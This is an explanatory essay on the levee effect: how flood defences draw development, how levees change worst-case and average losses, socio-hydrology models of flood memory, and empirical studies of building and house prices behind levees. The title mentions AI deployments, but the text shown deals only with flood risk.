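# The levee effect and the communication of residual risk, from flood defences to AI deployments

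## Flood defences, residual risk and the levee effect

A levee, called a dike in many countries, is an embankment or wall that keeps river or sea water off low land. Levees stop most of the floods that would otherwise cover the land behind them, but no levee stops every flood. The residual risk is the risk that remains when the levee works as its builders intended, plus the risk that it fails. The levee effect is the increase in exposure or vulnerability that a levee causes on the land behind it. People build more there, or prepare less for a flood, than they would have without the levee, so a flood that gets through does more harm.

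Whether this happens is a separate question from whether it ever cancels the levee's benefit, and a little arithmetic helps to distinguish the two.

### Design floods, overtopping and breach

A flooding river spreads across its floodplain, the flat land on either side of its channel. A levee confines the water to a narrower strip, where it rises higher than it would if it could spread. To set the levee's height, engineers first choose a design flood, the largest flood the levee must hold back. They use records of past flows to estimate how often the river reaches a given flow, work out how high the water would stand at the site at that flow, and build to that level with some margin. The design flood is normally smaller than the largest flood the river could produce, because each extra foot of levee costs more and is needed less often.

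Flood records are short, and estimates based on them can differ widely. The American geographer Gilbert White (1945) reported in *Human Adjustment to Floods* that several investigators' figures for the rarest floods on the Tennessee River at Chattanooga differed by as much as 400 per cent, even though the records there were fairly good. Many towns did without such estimates and assumed that the highest flood on record would never come again. After a flood in 1930, Brady, Texas, built a masonry wall to protect its business district, but a slightly larger flood ran over it in 1935. The town then built an earth levee three feet higher. A flood ran over that too in 1938, with a flow of 86,000 cubic feet per second, compared with 48,400 in 1930. A year later the US Army Corps of Engineers estimated the largest probable flood on that stretch of the creek at 206,000 cubic feet per second.

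Brady flooded by overtopping, in which water runs over a levee that is still standing. Water can also get in through a breach, the collapse of part of a levee. Overtopping often leads to a breach, because the falling water scours away the landward side of the bank, but a levee can also breach while the river is well below its top if seepage has weakened it or if it was badly built. The 1916 flood on the lower Mississippi broke through many weak levees in this way, and in *The Levee Love Affair*, the geographer Graham Tobin (1995) traced levee failures partly to faults in design, planning, construction and maintenance. A levee's design flood is therefore the largest flood it can hold back, and it may fail in a smaller one.

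Levees can also make floods higher. When neighbouring districts along the Illinois and Yazoo rivers built levees in competition with one another, they left less room for the water and raised flood crests several feet above the heights the builders had expected. Each district's levee therefore reduced the protection that another district had paid for.

### What a yearly chance adds up to

A 100-year flood is one that a river has a 1% chance of equalling or exceeding in any one year. The name misleads people into thinking that such a flood comes only once a century. White warned in the 1940s that these figures do not imply regular intervals, and that a "ten-year flood" need not occur in every ten-year period. He added that the estimate is only as good as the data behind it.

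Suppose that the chance stays the same from year to year and that each year is independent of the last. The chance of getting through one year without a 100-year flood is 0.99. The chance of getting through thirty years, the length of a common American mortgage, is 0.99 multiplied by itself thirty times, which comes to about 0.74. So the chance of at least one such flood during the mortgage is

1 − 0.99^30 = 0.26, or 26%.

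A flood with a yearly chance of 0.5%, or 1 in 200, has a 14% chance of happening at least once in 30 years (1 − 0.995^30 = 0.14). White's ten-year flood has a 65% chance of happening at least once in any ten years.

A household that buys a home behind a levee built to hold the 100-year flood has about a one in four chance of seeing a flood too large for the levee before it pays off the mortgage. That figure excludes the chance that the levee breaches in a smaller flood. About three in four households will see no flood too large for the levee, and may reasonably feel that the levee has removed the risk.

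### A worked example

Risk has three ingredients. The hazard is the flood itself: how likely it is, how deep and how fast. Exposure is the people, property or activity that the water would reach. Vulnerability is how much harm each exposed person or building would suffer, given its preparation; a house on stilts is less vulnerable than a bungalow. In the simplest case the average yearly loss is the product of the three:

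yearly chance of a flood × number of houses reached × share of each house's value lost.

An invented town has 100 houses on a floodplain. The river floods them one year in twenty on average, and each flood destroys them all, after which the owners rebuild. The average loss is 100 ÷ 20, or 5 houses a year. The town then builds a levee that cuts the yearly chance of a flood to 1 in 200, counting overtopping and breach together. Over the next few decades, the 100 houses become 400. The average loss is now 400 ÷ 200, or 2 houses a year.

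| Situation | Houses | Yearly chance of flood | Average loss per year | Loss in one flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No levee | 100 | 1 in 20 | 5 houses | 100 houses |
| Levee, no growth | 100 | 1 in 200 | 0.5 houses | 100 houses |
| Levee, fourfold growth | 400 | 1 in 200 | 2 houses | 400 houses |
| Levee, tenfold growth | 1,000 | 1 in 200 | 5 houses | 1,000 houses |

The levee alone reduces the average loss by 4.5 houses a year, and the growth behind it adds back 1.5. The average loss is still well below its old level of 5, even though a flood that gets past the levee will destroy four times as many houses as any flood before it. For the average loss to exceed 5, the town would need more than 1,000 houses, so exposure would have to grow more than tenfold. In general, it follows from the product above that if vulnerability does not change, the average loss rises only when exposure grows by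 a larger factor than the levee reduces the chance of a flood.

Vulnerability may well rise, though, which lowers the threshold. Suppose residents before the levee knew the river, kept their valuables upstairs and lost only 40% of a house's value in each flood. The old average loss was then 2 houses' worth a year. If their successors behind the levee take no such care and lose everything in a flood, the new average with 400 houses is also 2. There are four times as many houses and each loses two and a half times as much, which cancels the whole tenfold gain.

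People in the two towns also experience flooding very differently. Over thirty years, the town without a levee has a 79% chance of at least one flood, compared with the 14% worked out above for the town with the levee. Most generations of homeowners behind the levee will never see it fail, so they can learn very little from experience about what would happen if it did.

### Three claims in one phrase

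The term "levee effect" can mean that defences attract development, that they raise the worst-case loss, or that they raise total risk. In the example, the number of houses quadrupled and the worst-case loss rose from 100 houses to 400, but total risk, measured as the average yearly loss, fell by more than half. Evidence that a town grew behind its levee is therefore not enough to show that the levee made the town less safe on average.

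The growth alone does not show that the levee attracted anyone. The town might have grown from 100 houses to 400 without it, as many towns did in the same decades. Showing attraction requires a comparison with what would have happened without the levee, which is difficult to make. The worst-case loss is simpler to assess because it depends on how much is in the water's path, regardless of why people built there. A claim about total risk requires the most evidence: the growth that the defence caused, the change in how much each house would lose, and a realistic estimate of how far the defence has reduced the chance of a flood.

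The size of a single loss matters as well as the average. Losing 400 houses in one night differs from losing 2 houses a year for two centuries, although the totals are equal, because it can overwhelm rescuers, leave nobody nearby with a dry spare room, and bankrupt whoever promised to pay. The first American companies to sell flood insurance, in the 1890s, failed because of the claims they faced, and the floods of 1899 destroyed the head office of one of them, at Cairo, Illinois. More than thirty companies had returned to the business by 1927, when floods drove them out again.

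Growth behind a levee can be the result of sensible decisions. Floodplains are flat and often fertile, with water and railways nearby, and making them usable is one of the reasons for building levees. Suppose each new house in the invented town is worth $300,000. At a yearly chance of 1 in 200, flooding costs its owner an average of $1,500 a year. If living there rather than in the next best place is worth more than that to the household, building the house was sensible, at least if the household knows of the cost and bears it. The effect on flood losses also depends on where the 300 new households would otherwise have lived. Moving from high ground would have added 1.5 houses a year to the national loss, while moving from another floodplain that flooded one year in 20 would have cut the households' own losses from 15 houses a year to 1.5.

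Problems usually start with the proviso about who bears the cost. If taxpayers fund both the levee and the repairs after a flood, they pay most of the $1,500 while the household enjoys the site.

### Gilbert White and the two names

White made this complaint in *Human Adjustment to Floods*, a University of Chicago doctoral dissertation published in 1945. He wrote in its opening pages that floods are acts of God, but flood losses are largely "acts of man". American policy had treated floods as a matter for engineers, who asked whether a place warranted protection and built the works if the benefits seemed to exceed the cost. White wanted officials to weigh eight kinds of response together, including warnings and evacuation, sturdier buildings, insurance, and limits on land use. *The significance of Gilbert F. White's 1945 paper 'Human adjustments to floods'* (Macdonald, Chester and colleagues,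 2012) credits the work with changing how scholars think about hazard and risk in general.

Later writers also commonly credit White with discovering the levee effect, though his text is more cautious. He held that federal protection works drew new occupants onto floodplains that might otherwise have stayed empty or thinly settled, and that policy "tacitly encouraged" further building because Congress had not made federal help conditional on limiting it. He noted that speculators had already bought large parts of the Yazoo backwater area in the hope that protection would make settlement possible. But he wrote that levees in particular apparently cause no major changes in urban land use. He thought they tended to stabilise the existing use of the protected area and to discourage dense building outside it.

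He was firm that levees have a special disadvantage, because a flood that overtops a levee causes the maximum loss, whereas other flood works, such as reservoirs, still prevent some of the damage when a flood exceeds their capacity. He was most tentative about total risk. He thought it possible, on what he called "meager evidence", that protection by reservoirs and channel works might draw in enough building to raise average yearly losses, but he did not say this of levees.

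White also saw benefits in flood protection, and counted denser use of protected land among them. He gave the example of a business district expanding on its floodplain, as had happened in Ohio's Miami Valley after the flood of 1913. On his first page, he uses the citizens of New Orleans as an example of wise adjustment, describing them going about their business behind a levee with the river high above their streets.

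Researchers usually trace the term "levee effect" to Tobin's 1995 article, fifty years after White's work. In 2006 the planning scholar Raymond Burby introduced "safe development paradox" for the broader claim that measures which make a hazardous place safer raise the losses of a later disaster there. His term covers subsidised insurance and building codes as well as levees. The claim is about the size of the disaster when it comes, so the invented town fits it fully. Its levee has cut the average loss from 5 houses a year to 2, but the next flood will destroy 400.

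## Models of how protection and settlement affect each other

The example of the invented town assumed that it grew from 100 houses to 400. Researchers in socio-hydrology, the study of how people and water systems change each other, have tried to derive such growth instead. In their models, a flood affects where people settle and how high they build their levees, and both affect the next flood. The best-known models come from a group led by the hydrologists Giuliano Di Baldassarre and Alberto Viglione, which published three versions between 2013 and 2015, the last of which is the simplest.

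### The equations

*Debates—Perspectives on socio-hydrology* (Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues, 2015) uses four quantities to describe a floodplain community. D is the density of settlement on the floodplain, from 0 (empty) to 1 (full). H is the height of the levee in metres. M is the community's memory of floods. F is the share of the settlement that a flood destroys, from 0 to 1.

High water reaches the town at irregular intervals, and W is the height it would reach on an unconfined river. Because a levee narrows the river, the actual height is W + ξH, where ξ is 0.2, so each metre of levee adds 20 centimetres. If that height is no greater than H, the town stays dry. If it is greater, the water overtops the levee and

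F = 1 − exp(−(W + ξH) / α_H), with α_H = 10 metres.

Damage rises with the height of the water, quickly at first and then more slowly. One metre of water destroys about 10% of the settlement, and ten metres destroys 63%.

After a flood, the community may raise its levee by

R = ε(W + ξH − H), with ε = 1.1.

R, the height added to the levee, is the height by which the water exceeded the old levee, plus a tenth. A community that builds this way is called a "technological society". A "green society" never builds, so its R is always zero, and it copes with floods only by thinning out its settlement.

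The remaining equations describe change over time. The authors combine slow changes and sudden ones in the same lines, but they are easier to follow apart. In the years between floods,

dD/dt = ρ(1 − D(1 + α_D M))
dH/dt = −κH
dM/dt = −μM

where dD/dt means the yearly rate at which D changes, and likewise for the others. With no memory of floods, density climbs towards 1 at a pace set by ρ, which is 0.03 a year. Memory lowers the ceiling to 1/(1 + α_D M). Since α_D is 5, a memory of 0.2 halves the density at which settlement stops growing. The levee hardly decays at all (κ is 0.00002 a year). Memory fades by about 6% a year (μ is 0.06), so half of it is gone after twelve years and 95% after fifty.

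When a flood enters the town, D falls by F × D, H rises by R, and memory, M, rises by F × D, the same amount the town has lost. Nothing else in the equations increases memory, so it fades in a town that stays dry.

### Two towns on one river

Both societies faced the same series of high waters, with an upward trend such as climate change might cause. Between 1950 and 1980, a run of similar floods struck the green society, and its losses shrank as memory of flooding built up and slowed new settlement. This is the adaptation effect, in which vulnerability tends to fall where floods are frequent. In the technological society, the levee kept out every high water from 1955 to 2045, so memory faded and people settled the floodplain. In 2048 an exceptional flood overtopped the levee and the society lost around 70%, whereas losses in the green society stayed between 5% and 25% throughout.

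A shorter example with the same equations and parameter values shows each step. Two towns each fill half of their floodplain, with no levee and no memory of floods. In year 0, a 3-metre flood destroys 26% of each town, or 13% of what a full floodplain would hold. Density falls to 0.37 and memory rises to 0.13. One town then builds a 3.3-metre levee. The water reaches 2.5 metres every ten years until year 50, and 5 metres in year 60.

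| Year | High water, before any levee effect | Loss without levee | Loss with levee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 m | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| 10 | 2.5 m | 10.6% | 0 |
| 20 | 2.5 m | 10.3% | 0 |
| 30 | 2.5 m | 10.0% | 0 |
| 40 | 2.5 m | 9.7% | 0 |
| 50 | 2.5 m | 9.6% | 0 |
| 60 | 5.0 m | 17.0% | 36.5% |

(Losses are percentages of what a full floodplain would hold.)

By year 60, the town with the levee has almost no memory of flooding left and its density has reached 0.84, while the town without one has been reminded by a flood every decade and has a density of 0.43. The last flood does more than twice as much damage in the first town as in the second. Most of the difference comes from the denser settlement, and a little comes from the levee, which has raised the water level to 5.66 metres. Because it raises the water level, the levee when new would not quite have held back a repeat of the 3-metre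 flood that prompted it.

Over the sixty years, however, the town without a levee loses a total of 80% of a full floodplain, while the town with one loses just under 50% and houses more people for most of that time. So in this model, as in the arithmetic of the invented town, the worst loss can be larger with a levee even though the total loss is smaller. If the five moderate high waters had never come, the levee would have had nothing to hold back and would only have raised the last flood, so its town would have lost slightly more in total. Di Baldassarre and colleagues emphasise the size of single disasters, citing historical work showing that recovery times lengthen very quickly once a population has lost more than 60%.

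The main real example given for the adaptation effect is the river Meuse, where a flood in 1995 did much less damage than one of similar size in 1993. Two years is very little time for people to leave a floodplain, so the improvement more likely came from better preparation. The 2015 equations have no separate term for preparation, so they may reproduce the pattern through the wrong mechanism.

### Levee costs, trust and fear

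An earlier version includes money and a false sense of security. Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues (2013), in *Socio-hydrology*, replaced density with two quantities: the size and wealth of the town, G, and its distance from the river, here written x. Between floods,

dG/dt = ρG(1 − x/λ_E)
dx/dt = (M − x/λ_P) × φ/√G

In the first line, the town grows fastest beside the river, where trade is easiest, and stops growing at a distance λ_E. In the second line, memory of floods pushes the town away from the river and economic attraction draws it back, with λ_P setting the balance. φ is the rate at which people can build new property, and dividing by √G makes a large town move slowly. After a flood, the town raises its levee only if the damage exceeded the cost of raising it and the town can still afford the work.

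Memory then rises by the full damage F if the town leaves its levee as it is, but by only α_S × F if the town raises it. α_S is set at 0.5, so raising the levee halves that increase. Complacency about new levees is therefore an assumption built into the model.

They ran the equations for 2,000 years on an imaginary settlement called WetTown, at three prices for levees. At the lowest price the town built a levee after its first flood, and at the highest it never built one. At the middle price it could not afford a levee until around year 700. Before then, its floods were frequent and moderate. Afterwards, the levee prevented some floods but made others worse, because the town had moved closer to the river and the river now ran higher.

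Cheap levees could help or hurt WetTown's growth, depending on a single maintenance parameter. When levees lost about half their height in 200 years, the town with the cheapest levees grew the least of the three. When they lost only about 5%, it grew the most, although the rare floods that reached it were more severe.

Too much fear of floods can also ruin a town. In *Insights from socio-hydrology modelling on dealing with flood risk*, Viglione, Di Baldassarre and colleagues (2014) varied how long a model community remembers floods, how much risk it accepts and how far it trusts new levees, and ran each combination through 1,000 random flood histories. Towns with short memories and a strong appetite for risk settled beside the river, and floods destroyed them. Towns that forgot nothing and distrusted their levees moved so far away that their economies withered. Many combinations in between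 did well, including trusting towns with long memories. Viglione and colleagues concluded that high trust in levees harms a community only when combined with short memory and a strong appetite for risk.

For some combinations, the order of the floods alone determined whether the town thrived or disappeared. A long period without floods while the town was still small let it settle too near the water. Two real towns with identical habits could therefore have opposite histories, so it is hard to infer habits from one town's history.

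### Households, governments and insurers

All three versions treat a community as a single decision-maker. Agent-based models give each household or institution its own rules, and the overall pattern emerges from their separate decisions. In one such model, a household behind a levee can ignore the risk, protect its own home or complain to the government, and the government weighs the complaints against a cost-benefit analysis when deciding whether to raise the levee. The model also produces both the levee effect and the adaptation effect. A model of Camden, a London borough prone to flooding from heavy rain, adds home buyers and sellers, a developer and an insurer. In its simulations, protection works reduce the flood risk while new development raises it, and a national scheme that keeps premiums affordable comes under growing strain.

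Other models cover a much larger area. Haer (2019) simulated river flooding across the European Union, with governments and households adapting separately. Haer, Husby and colleagues (2020) then included the paradox in a risk analysis for the same area in *The safe development paradox*. Their simulations indicate that government protection can make residents less inclined to protect their own homes, and that steering households towards rational decisions can increase those efforts. Breen, Kebede and König apply the approach to coastal defences in *Agent-based socio-spatial modelling of coupled human-flood interactions along the UK coast*. In *Regional Inequalities in Flood Insurance Affordability and Uptake under Climate Change*, Tesselaar, Botzen and colleagues use it to study who will be able to afford flood insurance.

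Most large projections of flood risk leave these responses out. In a 2017 global study, Philip Ward and co-authors found that the benefits of protection against frequent floods often exceed the cost of building it. They made the common assumption that future exposure depends on economic and population trends and not on the protection itself, as Di Baldassarre (2018) points out in *Response Letter*, a reply to referees that includes the revised text of an opinion article.

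If the invented town would have grown to 400 houses without the levee, the levee cuts the average loss from 20 houses a year to 2, a saving of 18. If the levee attracted all 300 of the new houses, the average loss without it would have been 5 houses a year, so the saving is only 3. But this smaller figure leaves out whatever the 300 households gained by moving there.

### Informed choice

Economists have emphasised that gain. Di Baldassarre reports that Stéphane Hallegatte argued in 2017 that protection can increase potential losses and still bring benefits through more investment and economic activity. On this view, people who move behind a levee may fully understand the risk.

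The sensible buyer in the invented town follows a simple rule. Let b be the yearly value of the site to a household over the next best place, p the yearly chance of a flood and L the loss if one comes. An informed household moves in when

b > p × L.

For each $300,000 house in the town, the levee cuts the expected flood loss, p × L, from $15,000 a year to $1,500. Every household for which the site is worth between $1,500 and $15,000 a year now has good reason to move in. The town grows and its next disaster will be larger, even though nobody has forgotten the flood risk.

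A complacent household makes the same comparison with too low a value of p. If it believes that the levee has ended the risk, it will move in for any gain. A household that gains $500 a year from the site loses an average of $1,000 a year by living there. A household that gains $5,000 moves in whether it is informed or complacent. The two accounts therefore differ only in their predictions for households that gain less than $1,500, and a map of new houses behind a levee cannot show how many households are in that group.

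The accounts predict different responses when people's knowledge or memory changes but the actual risk stays the same. If buyers are already informed, an accurate notice of the remaining risk should not change house prices, building or insurance, and development should not speed up merely because more years have passed since the last flood. If buyers are complacent, a notice should lower demand, mostly among those with little to gain from the site, and building should speed up as memories of the last flood fade. Prices can also help distinguish the accounts, because informed buyers who bear their own losses would pay less for a house behind the levee than for an equally attractive one on high ground, by an amount that reflects the $1,500 a year.

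Two complications could make the test misleading. Well-informed people will also disregard flood losses if taxpayers pay for them, so the test must use households that pay for their own losses. And where nobody knows how strong a levee is, each decade without a flood is some evidence that it is sound, so sensible people would also worry a little less. The test therefore works best where a reliable estimate of the risk was public from the start.

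Modellers can simulate both accounts and compare the results. Di Baldassarre describes a 2017 simulation in which Haer and co-authors compared households that weigh losses by their true probabilities with households that give those probabilities the wrong weight. Such a comparison shows what each kind of household would do, but not which kind better describes the people living behind real levees.

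### Tests against real places

In their 2013 paper, Di Baldassarre and colleagues compare WetTown with a real town, Occhiobello, on the river Po in Italy. Levee heights and population there rose together from the late nineteenth century. Growth paused during the Second World War, stopped much more sharply after a flood in 1951, and resumed once higher levees were in place. The model produces this sequence. But the parallel rise cannot show whether levees drove population growth or the reverse, and the 1951 flood came from a levee failure, whereas in the model water enters only by overtopping the levees.

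Modellers have also used the approach to study Rome and the floodplain of the Tiber, and Carr, Seebauer and Lun (2024), in *Exploring public and private flood adaptation with an empirically grounded socio-hydrological model*, have worked on tying such a model more closely to evidence. A good fit to one place proves little, however, because, as Di Baldassarre and colleagues concede, anyone can fit a single site given enough parameters. They prefer to test whether a model reproduces general patterns, such as the levee effect and the adaptation effect. Yet they drew their assumptions from general observations of the same kind, so this is not an independent test. Reproducing the patterns does show that fading memory and a levee can together turn frequent small floods into rare disasters without any outside influence. It doesn't show that fading memory was the cause in a given town, since the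 floodplain would also fill if people settled there knowing the risk.

The assumptions differ in how much evidence supports them. Measurements at 203 river gauges in Illinois and Iowa support the claim that levees raise high water. The 2013 paper bases its claim that only floods build awareness largely on interviews with 400 people in flood-prone areas. Of these, 90% named past experience as the main source of their awareness, and 5% mentioned official information. The interviews are fair evidence that experience matters most, but much weaker support for leaving everything else out of the model. Viglione and colleagues acknowledge an opposite assumption, that people who have just been through a major flood don't expect another like it soon.

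Critics from the social sciences have objected that equations like these need strong theories of social behaviour, and that the available theories are underdeveloped or disputed. Ridolfi (2020) responded by combining the model with cultural theory to test a social theory within it. Patricia Gober and Howard Wheater objected more specifically in 2015 that collective memory is far more complicated than a single number that declines over time, because news media can amplify or dampen people's sense of risk and campaigners can keep floods on the public agenda. Di Baldassarre and colleagues agreed, but replied that experience of floods remains the main influence on awareness.

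Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2021), in *Socio-meteorology*, showed what difference the missing pieces can make. In their model, preparedness is a weighted average of memory and trust in flood warnings:

preparedness = γ × memory + (1 − γ) × trust.

Trust rises after a correct warning and falls after a false alarm or a missed flood. With memory alone (γ = 1), preparedness sinks to zero if no flood comes for long enough. With both memory and trust, a town that trusts its warnings can stay prepared after it has forgotten its last flood, although a string of false alarms can undo this. Sawada and colleagues found that where floods are frequent, the model behaves similarly with and without trust. Trust matters more where floods are rare, as they are behind a good levee. The earlier models predict disaster under these conditions.

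The size of the effect remains uncertain for the same reason. The 2015 paper varied the rate of forgetting from 1.5% to 24% a year, so that a memory took between 46 and three years to fade by half. The technological society suffered larger disasters at every rate, but slower forgetting made them smaller. Nobody has measured the rate well enough to choose a value for a particular town, and the authors describe the 2013 version as "an educated hypothesis", not a predictive tool for a particular location.

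Flood protection may make households take fewer precautions in some countries and more in others. Di Baldassarre cites surveys in Germany and France in which households in protected areas took more precautions than those in unprotected areas, or were more likely to have flood insurance. The insurance finding is explained by how German insurance works. He and his co-authors call for comparing urban growth in neighbouring areas, one with a levee and one without, to estimate what would have happened if nobody had built the levee.

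## Land and housing records: whether levees draw development

Gilbert White produced the first national evidence on whether flood defences draw building onto floodplains. He led a group of six at the University of Chicago who used aerial photographs and counts of buildings on the ground to study how American towns had spread over their floodplains. The group published its results in 1958 as *Changes in urban occupance of flood plains in the United States*. The magazine Resources reported the main finding the following year: average yearly flood losses had kept rising, at a pace that had not noticeably slowed, although the federal government had spent $4 billion on reducing flood danger in the 21 years since 1936. Some developers had put up new buildings on a floodplain before work on the announced defences had begun. White's group wrote that the Army Corps of Engineers was, against its own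 inclinations, "one of the major real estate developers in the country".

Rising losses fit the levee effect, but they would also fit a country that was growing anyway. White's group also noted that floodplains attracted development for reasons unrelated to flood defences. Road builders liked the level land, and housing, trade and industry were likely to follow the new expressways. People had also been crowding onto floodplains long before 1936. In 1891, after surveying floodplains across the country, the scientist WJ McGee complained that a growing population had "rushed into" the path of the floods. The US Geological Survey's *Extent and development of urban flood plains* (1974), which covered 26 urban areas, put the developed share of the floodplain at 57% in the median area and 97% in Great Falls, Montana. Because these figures cover floodplains in general, they cannot show how much of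 the development was due to levees.

### Growth that was coming anyway

Comparing land behind levees with land that has none can mislead, because governments do not place levees at random. In CapRadio's *Scientists Say Levees Can Increase Flood Risk And Long Term Damage* (2016), for example, the earth scientist Nicholas Pinter said the levees in Sacramento's Natomas district were meant to encourage billions of dollars' worth of construction. On his account, the plan to build came first, and both the levees and the houses followed from it. The houses might not have been possible without the levees, but the same levees would not have produced the same growth in a district where nobody wanted to build.

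Levees also tend to protect land near existing towns, where people have reason to build anyway. Lin, McDermott and Michaels studied building along the entire US Atlantic and Gulf coasts. Judging by the homes standing in 1990, earlier generations had avoided low, flood-prone ground. But between 1990 and 2010, people added homes there about as fast as in safer places, and faster within densely built coastal areas. The researchers find it hard to explain this by ignorance or moral hazard (taking more risk when somebody else will pay for the losses) alone. They conclude that people accept the risk to live near a city.

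Houses can even come before a levee and lead the government to build it. In 1977, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described people who settle on a floodplain because they expect the government to protect them once they are there. *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments* (Ouazad and Kahn, 2025) quotes this passage and builds the expectation into a simulation of American cities. In the simulation, a government that could not commit to a long-term plan built a much larger levee system than one that could, and three to four times as many people moved onto the floodplain.

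These problems can bias a comparison in either direction. If officials choose places that are about to grow, a simple comparison overstates the levee's effect, because some of the growth would have happened without it. If builders start before the levee is finished, the comparison can understate the effect. Suppose a district builds 10 houses a year, then 15 a year once the government announces a levee, and 20 a year once the levee is complete. The full increase is 100%, but a researcher who compares only the periods just before and after completion will report 33%.

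### Counting new houses

Most modern studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in protected places with the change in unprotected ones over the same years. Suppose one district builds 20 houses a year before its levee and 48 a year afterwards. A second district, without a levee, builds 10 a year in the first period and 16 in the second. Building in the second district rose by 60%, so the first would probably have reached 32 houses a year without a levee. It built 48, which is 50% more. The method accounts for lasting differences between the districts, such as one always building twice as fast. It cannot account for a change that affected only the first district at about the same time, such as a new bridge or the growth plan that prompted the levee.

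*A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) makes this kind of comparison, using a regression suited to counts such as the number of new houses. It found that new levees raised the rate of house building by more than 50% compared with areas without one.

The invented town shows what an effect of about this size would mean. It gained 300 houses after it built its levee. If the levee raised the rate of building by 50%, then 200 of them would have come anyway and the levee attracted 100. Without a levee, the town would have had 300 houses and an average loss of 15 a year. With the levee it has 400 houses and loses 2 a year, of which the extra 100 houses account for 0.5. A 50% faster rate of building can never leave the town with more than 50% more houses than it would otherwise have had, while its levee cuts the chance of a flood tenfold. Growth alone would cancel the benefit only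 if the levee reduced the chance of a flood by a third or less. Even if each house also lost two and a half times as much, because residents had stopped taking precautions, the average loss would be at most

1.5 × 2.5 ÷ 10 = 0.375

of what it would have been without the levee. So an effect of the size that Georgic and Klaiber found makes the worst flood worse, but it comes nowhere near to cancelling the benefit of a good levee.

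They also found that the effect lasted for decades and weakened over time. The weakening is some evidence against fading memory as the main cause, because fading memory would make building speed up. It fits better with people responding promptly to a real fall in risk. But the effect would also weaken if builders used up the best plots first, or if residents trusted the levee completely from its first day.

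The comparison areas are the main weakness. A levee may draw houses away from a neighbouring district, and the comparison then counts each of those houses twice. Suppose two districts would each have built 30 houses a year, and a levee in the first draws 10 of them from the second. The first now builds 40 and the second 20, so the levee appears to have doubled the rate of building. In fact, it has raised the rate in the first district by a third and left the total for the two districts unchanged.

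Protected places may also have been growing faster before they got levees. Shirai (2022) checked for this directly in his doctoral thesis, *Essays in Infrastructure Economics*. He studied the levees that followed the Flood Control Act of 1936, which made flood control a national programme. Army engineers had surveyed 190 rivers beforehand, and the government gave priority to places with many people, severe recent floods and potential for development. Shirai's sample was 869 counties along the rivers where the surveys reported a flood problem. By 2000, 451 of these counties had levees and 418 did not.

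In 1930, the typical county that would later have levees already had about 50% more people than the typical county that would not. Its housing stock had grown by 13% during the 1920s, compared with 5% in the others. The table shows the difference in growth between leveed and other counties before and after the federal programme began, with a positive figure meaning that the leveed counties grew more.

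| Extra growth in leveed counties | No adjustment | Adjusted for state, rainfall, dams and earlier trends | Also matched on earlier characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houses, 1900–1930 | +20% | +15% | −4% |
| Population, 1900–1930 | +17% | +15% | −3% |
| Houses, 1930–2000 | 0% | −6% | −20% |
| Population, 1930–2000 | +10% | −2% | −11% |

The counties that would get levees were already growing faster before the programme started, and the usual statistical controls did not remove the difference. Shirai removed most of it by giving more weight to the unprotected counties that had most resembled the leveed ones. The last column uses this weighting, so it is the fairest comparison. In that column, the leveed counties grew less than the unprotected ones after 1930, although none of the differences for that period is statistically distinguishable from zero.

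Shirai's county figures do not refute the finding of *A Flood of Construction*. The margin of error for houses runs from about 44% fewer to 15% more, and a county is much larger than the land behind its levees. If a tenth of a county's houses stand behind a levee, and the levee increases their number by half, the county total rises by only 5%. If people move from the county's hills to its floodplain, the total stays the same even though exposure has risen. The figures are good evidence that levees did not transform the growth of whole counties, but weak evidence about the land right behind the levee.

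### Maps and tax records

Maps of built-up land can show development on the protected floodplain itself. Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, combined records of thousands of levee systems from a national database with about seventy years of annual US land-use maps. They aligned the records by the year each levee was built, so that levees from 1950 and 1980 both start at year zero. They then averaged the records and compared the speed of urban expansion before and after that year. After levee construction, expansion sped up more on the protected floodplains than in the surrounding counties. The effect was stronger in the central and western United States.

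Counties varied widely around the average. Among those that Ding and colleagues show separately, towns grew much faster after the levee in some, more slowly in others, and too unevenly in a few to show a clear change. Comparing towns with the surrounding county accounts for regional booms and slumps, but not for the possibility that officials put levees where they expected growth. It can also exaggerate the effect if the levee moved building from one part of the county to another.

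Ding and colleagues also report that the effect changed over time. They think legislation and regulation may have gradually reversed it, a claim that depends on comparing policies as well as maps. Other causes could produce a similar pattern. Growth must slow as a floodplain runs out of empty land. If levees attract less building as they age, as Georgic and Klaiber found, their average effect would also fall as the stock of levees aged. The Corps built levees fastest in the 1960s, so much of its stock was decades old by the end of the century. Separating these explanations would require comparing levees of the same age in different decades, on floodplains with similar amounts of land left.

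Ding and colleagues interpret the faster growth as a sign that people had come to see floodplains as more habitable. That is likely, since a levee does make the land more habitable, but maps cannot show whether residents are informed about the risk or complacent. The researchers acknowledge that they measured only urban expansion associated with levees, and that a better definition of the levee effect would include the risk itself.

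For his doctoral thesis, *Evaluating the effects of induced development on flood hazards and losses*, Longenecker (2019) used tax records on the location, value and age of homes in eight American cities, among them Minot in North Dakota, Tulsa and Sacramento. He compared land behind levees with land outside the floodplain, before and after the levees were built. Levees were associated with a rising value of homes exposed to flooding, and with greater vulnerability, because accrediting a levee ends the requirement to buy flood insurance.

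High ground is a questionable stand-in for a floodplain without a levee. Many towns began beside a river and spread outwards, so the two kinds of land can fill up at different times for reasons unrelated to floods. An unprotected floodplain elsewhere would be a closer match, but its town might have very different prospects. Tax records add another bias because they list only the buildings that still stand. They leave out houses that were demolished or destroyed by floods, so a district rebuilt after a flood can look as if it had been almost empty before. Eight cities are also too few to represent the country, and several of them are well known for their floods.

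### House prices

If a levee makes a place more attractive, house prices there should rise even before new development begins. Bradt and Aldy (2023), in *Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience*, studied levees the Corps had built since 1990. They compared sales of the same home before and after construction, which removes most of the differences between one house and another. They found that a levee raised the value of homes behind it by an average of 2.8%, and lowered the value of unprotected homes nearby, where it had made floods more likely, by as much as 1.1%. In a later version (Bradt and Aldy, 2025), the gain is 3–4% and the loss 1–5%.

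In the 2023 version, the losses nearby added up to $631 million, almost three quarters of the $862 million that protected homes gained. These losses matter for the other studies too, because a levee that makes neighbouring land more dangerous may slow building there. A study that uses that land for comparison will then overstate how much the levee sped up building behind it.

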